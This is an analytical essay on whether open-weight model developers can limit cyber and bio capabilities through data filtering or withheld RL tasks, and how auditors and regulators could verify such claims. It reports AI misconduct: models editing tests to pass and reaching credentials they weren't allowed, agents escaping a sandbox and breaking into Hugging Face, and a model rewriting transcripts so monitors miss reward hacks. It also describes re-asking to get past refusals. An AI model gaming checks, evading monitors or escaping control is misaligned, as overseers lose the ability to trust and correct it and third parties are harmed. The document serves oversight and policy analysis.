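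### Why not use another model?

Filtering data or withholding training tasks, even in a way nobody could undo, would be pointless if an attacker could download an equally capable model trained without those limits. For biology, Wallace and colleagues cited the availability of other models as an argument for releasing gpt-oss.

How much a developer gains by limiting an open-weight model depends on the best alternative. Let *M* be the dangerous capability of the unrestricted model, *F* the most an attacker can get from the restricted one after retraining it, and *A* what the best other model offers. An attacker picks whichever is better, so the restriction lowers the attacker's capability by

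*B = max(A, M) − max(A, F)*

Suppose the unrestricted model scores 70 (*M*), the restricted model scores 50 (*F*) and the best alternative model scores 60 (*A*). The restriction then lowers the best score someone can get by 10 points rather than 20. If *A* is 75, the restriction doesn't lower it at all. If retraining raises *F* to 68, the reduction is only 2 points, even when the alternative is weaker. Filtering or withholding is therefore most useful in the strongest open-weight models, where it also matters most how hard it is to undo.

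Recent measurements show roughly how capable the alternatives are at cyber offence. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed-weight ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models released four months before it. In "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

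The network result is less certain, because AISI used fewer networks than short tasks, and a model with enough hacking skill can still stall on a network if it loses track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. Further RL on hacking exercises might shorten it more, but AISI didn't test that.

Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a long attempt at the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, although DeepSeek got less far on average. Safeguards did little to prevent the attempts. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI only had to ask again a few times to get past this.

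If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, an equivalent of Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, would appear between August and November. AISI warns against this extrapolation because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large jumps that open-weight developers may not repeat on schedule. A later test supports the warning. According to The Decoder, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that the open-weight Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and couldn't reach the hardest levels of ExploitBench. But it helped with exploits and attacks without any resistance.

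An attacker who wants to break into weakly protected systems can thus already choose among open-weight models, and one developer withholding hacking exercises won't change that. No open-weight model yet gives attackers the skill of the best closed-weight models. The developer of the first one that could reach that level could still delay the spread of that skill by withholding the exercises, but only until a competitor catches up or someone else trains the model on them.

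In biology, the objection is strong for knowledge that existing models already have, since nobody can withdraw those models. It is weaker for future models, because an old unfiltered model keeps its facts but doesn't get better at planning or troubleshooting. A new model that combined the same facts with much better reasoning would be more dangerous than anything available before. Filtering the new model's pretraining data could prevent that combination, unless an attacker gets the facts from the old model and gives them to the new one to reason about. The open-book results of O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this attack could work for facts the old model gives correctly.

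Filtering would be more useful if most leading developers did it. Shilov and colleagues name OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the companies that filter pretraining data, and describe the practice as increasingly common. But the filters vary. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes filters for personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, but postpones filters for particular harms until future training.

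Developers who judge a release only by what it adds to existing models can also raise the risk a lot through many small steps. If each new open-weight model scores two points higher than the last on a test of dangerous capability, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet after ten releases the best available model scores 20 points higher. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend that developers also consider a model's absolute risk. By that standard, developers have reason to expect less from a filter when an unfiltered model is already available, but that model's existence doesn't make the next, more capable release safe.

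## How can outsiders check what was filtered or rewarded?

Filtering pretraining data or withholding tasks from RL training makes a release safer only if the developer did what it says it did, and outsiders can rarely check. A regulator, an auditor or a hospital choosing a model usually has only the finished model and the developer's summary of its training. The developer keeps the corpus, the classifier that filtered it and the RL environments private.

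### What a developer could disclose about a filter

A useful account of a filter would name the subject the developer wanted to remove, describe the classifier and its threshold, and list the training stages the filter covered. It would also give the share of documents removed, the filter's error rates, and a comparison of models trained with and without the filter.

The share removed is the easiest of these figures to publish, but it means little without the error rates. It equals

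*f = h · R / P*

where *h* is the hazardous share of the corpus, *R* is the share of hazardous documents that the filter catches, and *P* is the share of removed documents that really are hazardous. If 1% of a corpus is hazardous, a filter with an *R* of 95% and a *P* of 44% removes about 2.2% of the documents. A much worse filter, with an *R* of 50% and a *P* of 23%, also removes about 2.2%, but it leaves ten times as many hazardous documents behind.

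Even an auditor with full access to the corpus would struggle to measure what the filter missed. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* left about 375 million pretraining documents. If one in 100,000 of these were hazardous, 3,750 would remain, but a random sample of 10,000 documents would have a 90% chance of containing none. The auditor would do better to search the remaining documents with a different classifier and read those with the highest scores. The auditor could also plant documents with known content in the corpus before filtering and count how many the filter removes. These should be real documents, because Chen and colleagues found that a classifier's results on synthetic ones poorly predicted how well it would work in pretraining.

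Developers publish almost nothing about what they filter or reward. O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that some companies reported filtering for safety, but none described their methods, the amount of data they removed or the measured effect on the model's capabilities. *Deep Ignorance* reported all three, which its team could do because the filter targeted a harmless proxy for weapons knowledge. A company that filters actual weapons knowledge has a good reason to keep its blocklist secret, since the list would show an attacker what to look for. That is a much weaker reason to withhold error rates or the share of data removed, and the company could still show the list to a regulator in confidence.

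Even a long report can reveal little about filtering. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a 60-page report on the risk that Claude Mythos Preview might act against its developer's wishes, mentions "a limited set of automatic filters over much, but not all" of the training data, without listing the subjects they cover. The passage is about whether a model could plant harmful data for its successors to train on, and a footnote explains that Anthropic redacted some content there to protect its intellectual property.

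Outsiders can test the results of filtering more easily on an open-weight model. They can check its score on WMDP-Bio, then fine-tune it on unrelated text to see whether the knowledge comes back, as it did in models trained with circuit breaking. With a closed-weight model, refusals and classifiers interfere with these tests, so the developer has to switch them off for the tester.

### What a review of RL environments would examine

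For the calendar bug, a reviewer would first read the task and ask which skills it trains. Next, they would examine the scoring rule, including whether a model could pass by changing the tests and what information the grader receives. They would also check which tools the model has and whether it can reach the internet or other machines. Finally, they would read some of the highest-scoring attempts to see how the model earned its reward.

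Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked the environments for loopholes and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. It found and fixed many problems but missed some, and it has not measured how well the process works.

Anthropic also looked for environments that might reward a model for seeking power. An early version of Mythos Preview scored each environment out of 100, based on information about how it worked. No environment scored above 18, and Anthropic reviewed every one that scored above 5, along with the 0.3% for which the automated review kept failing. Anthropic published a slightly shortened version of the prompt, so outsiders can at least judge what the model was asked. A regulator could ask for a similar score for hacking, based on how much a model gains in each environment from finding or using security flaws. But it would need a different judge, since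 a model that trains in these environments isn't independent.

During training, other software monitors the model's attempts at tasks. Anthropic tested an important part of this monitoring system on known kinds of reward hacking, and it caught about 90% of those kinds often enough to raise a serious alarm. The misses included a model that did only the part of the task that counted towards its score, and one that stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. In a harder test, Mythos Preview could rewrite transcripts of detected hacks up to 50 times and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, and about 40% of the hacks fell below the alarm threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. Few developers publish how often their own checks fail.

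The same report describes a technical error that gave the reward code access to the model's private reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes. The error also affected the training of the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic tries to hide this reasoning from its graders so that the model has no incentive to disguise it. A developer can therefore be honest and still be wrong about what it rewarded, which is a strong argument for giving auditors the code and logs as well as a written description.

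Anthropic logs every RL attempt, so an investigator could review them later. For Opus 5, Anthropic used an older Claude model to summarise about 1.5 million attempts from the last phase of training, across thousands of environments. Claude models also read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person checked the noteworthy claims. The review found cases where Opus 5 edited tests to pass them or worked around restrictions to reach credentials it wasn't supposed to have.

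This review looked for misbehaviour, and its published results don't include the number of tasks that gave the model practice in security. The 400 full transcripts would be too few to determine that number anyway. If one transcript in 1,000 came from a hacking exercise, a random sample of 400 would miss all of them 67% of the time. A sample would need about 3,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Summaries of a million attempts are much better for finding rare tasks, provided the summarising model is told what to look for.

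Anthropic has also tried using a model to check its public account against internal records. Claude Mythos 5 compared a draft of Opus 5's alignment assessment with discussions in many of the company's internal chat channels. It found no misrepresentations in what it checked but pointed out two important shortcomings, and Anthropic revised the text. Outsiders can't normally make this comparison themselves, but they still have to trust Anthropic's version of it because the company built the reviewer and chose which channels to show it.

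Anthropic made the passages redacted from its Mythos Preview report available to its own staff and promised to show them to some external reviewers, who would comment on whether the redactions were justified. The same compromise is sensible for RL environments, because publishing them would give competitors free training material and could let future models train on the tests.

### The pauses of 2026 and safety cases

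In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet by exploiting a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates web addresses into IP addresses.

After the first incident, OpenAI paused RL on models intended for release for two weeks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The second led it to stop training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. These pauses show that companies can rank RL environments by risk and stop some of them, so an outside auditor could start by asking for that ranking.

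On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any frontier RL run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI would apply the idea earlier, during training. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

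The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main safeguards. Developers should review RL datasets by hand and with AI agents, set graders to penalise exploits, and hide a model's reasoning from automated graders. They should also have models attack the sandboxes, the isolated environments where training takes place, to find weaknesses, and store transcripts where nobody can overwrite them, so that later investigators see the original record. Protected transcripts can't prove that the record is complete, though, because a developer could keep some tasks elsewhere.

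OpenAI's proposal leaves the decisions inside the company. Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that each stage of development now requires a safety review and that frontier models are trained without live internet access. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

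Outsiders could check some of OpenAI's claims fairly easily. The company replayed the record of the Hugging Face attack through its new monitoring system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. An auditor with the logs and the monitoring software could repeat the test. Two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, have already found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

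These safeguards are meant to stop a model from cheating or escaping during training. A developer could apply all of them and still train the model on thousands of hacking exercises in a sealed sandbox. A safety case that covered misuse would also have to list the skills the tasks teach and explain why the finished model won't be too dangerous to release.

### What the rules ask for

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring disclosure of both filtering and rewards. Most developers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request, but the public doesn't get to see it. The documentation has to cover where the training data came from, how the developer cleaned and filtered it, the training methods, and what the developer designed the model to optimise for. This last requirement is relevant to reinforcement learning, but a developer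 could probably meet it with a general description, without listing the tasks.

Companies can voluntarily use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that could pose the most serious risks, the Code lists filtering and cleaning the training data as an example of a safety measure. Companies choose measures that suit the risk, so the Code doesn't require them to filter out biology texts or meet a particular error rate.

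California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that lied about its weapons filter might break this law, but the law doesn't specifically require it to publish the filter's details. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a framework for complying with the Californian and EU rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might get around oversight. A risky RL run can therefore happen well before the framework's assessments apply to the model.

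In biology, some researchers want to control the data before any developer can train on it. One proposal, based on laboratory biosafety levels, would leave most biological data open and restrict access to a small part, such as new measurements of what makes a virus spread more easily. This would make checking simpler, because a regulator could ask the database's operators who had downloaded the restricted files instead of searching every developer's corpus. But restrictions can't recall data that is already public, and someone with approved access could pass the files on. The proposal has no obvious counterpart for cyber offence, since anyone can make new hacking exercises from ordinary software.

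### Verifying "not trained on cyber tasks"

It is much easier to prove that a model trained on something than to prove that it didn't. A single hacking exercise in the training logs would disprove a claim that the model never trained on cyber tasks, but confirming the claim would require a complete record of the training. The developer and the outside checkers would also have to agree on whether borderline tasks, such as fixing a program that crashes on a damaged image file, count as cyber tasks.

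A model can also gain hacking skill outside its own RL. Anthropic fine-tuned Mythos Preview early in its training on transcripts from earlier models. If one of those models had practised hacking, its transcripts could pass on some of the skill even if the new model's RL included no hacking. An auditor would have to trace synthetic data back through several generations of models. OpenAI's guidelines include the related measure of tracking where a misaligned model has written training data or graded other models.

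An auditor could compare the computing power a company used with the amount its disclosed training tasks should have needed. This might reveal a large hidden training run, but it wouldn't reveal a few hundred extra tasks. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss used 264 hacking challenges. If these were mixed into the roughly 100,000 reinforcement learning prompts that the Olmo team used, they would make up less than 0.3% of the total, which is probably too little to notice.

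Testing the finished model says more about its abilities than about how it got them. A high score might come from hacking exercises or from ordinary programming practice. Suppose an auditor initially gives a developer's claim a 50% chance of being true. If a model without cyber training would have a 30% chance of reaching the observed score, and a model with such training a 40% chance, the result lowers the probability that the claim is true only to

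*0.5 · 0.3 / (0.5 · 0.3 + 0.5 · 0.4) ≈ 43%*

A low score is also ambiguous, because the developer may have trained the model on hacking and later penalised it for hacking. The tester would have to try to bring the skill back with a few good demonstrations before concluding that the model lacks it.

An auditor could learn more from copies of the model saved at different points in RL than from the final version alone. If cyber scores rose steadily along with programming scores, general improvement would be a plausible explanation. If cyber scores jumped after the developer added a new batch of environments while programming scores stayed level, the auditor would know to inspect the tasks in that batch. This works only if the developer hands over every saved copy the auditor asks for.

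A regulator could also limit what a model can do, regardless of how it was trained. OpenAI has proposed shared capability limits based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so third parties can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist also concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would therefore be a poor way to detect what RL adds. Direct tests of hacking ability, run by an outside organisation with the safeguards switched off, would be more useful for deciding whether to allow a release. For an open-weight model, the regulator would also need to know how much further training raises the model's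 score on these tests.
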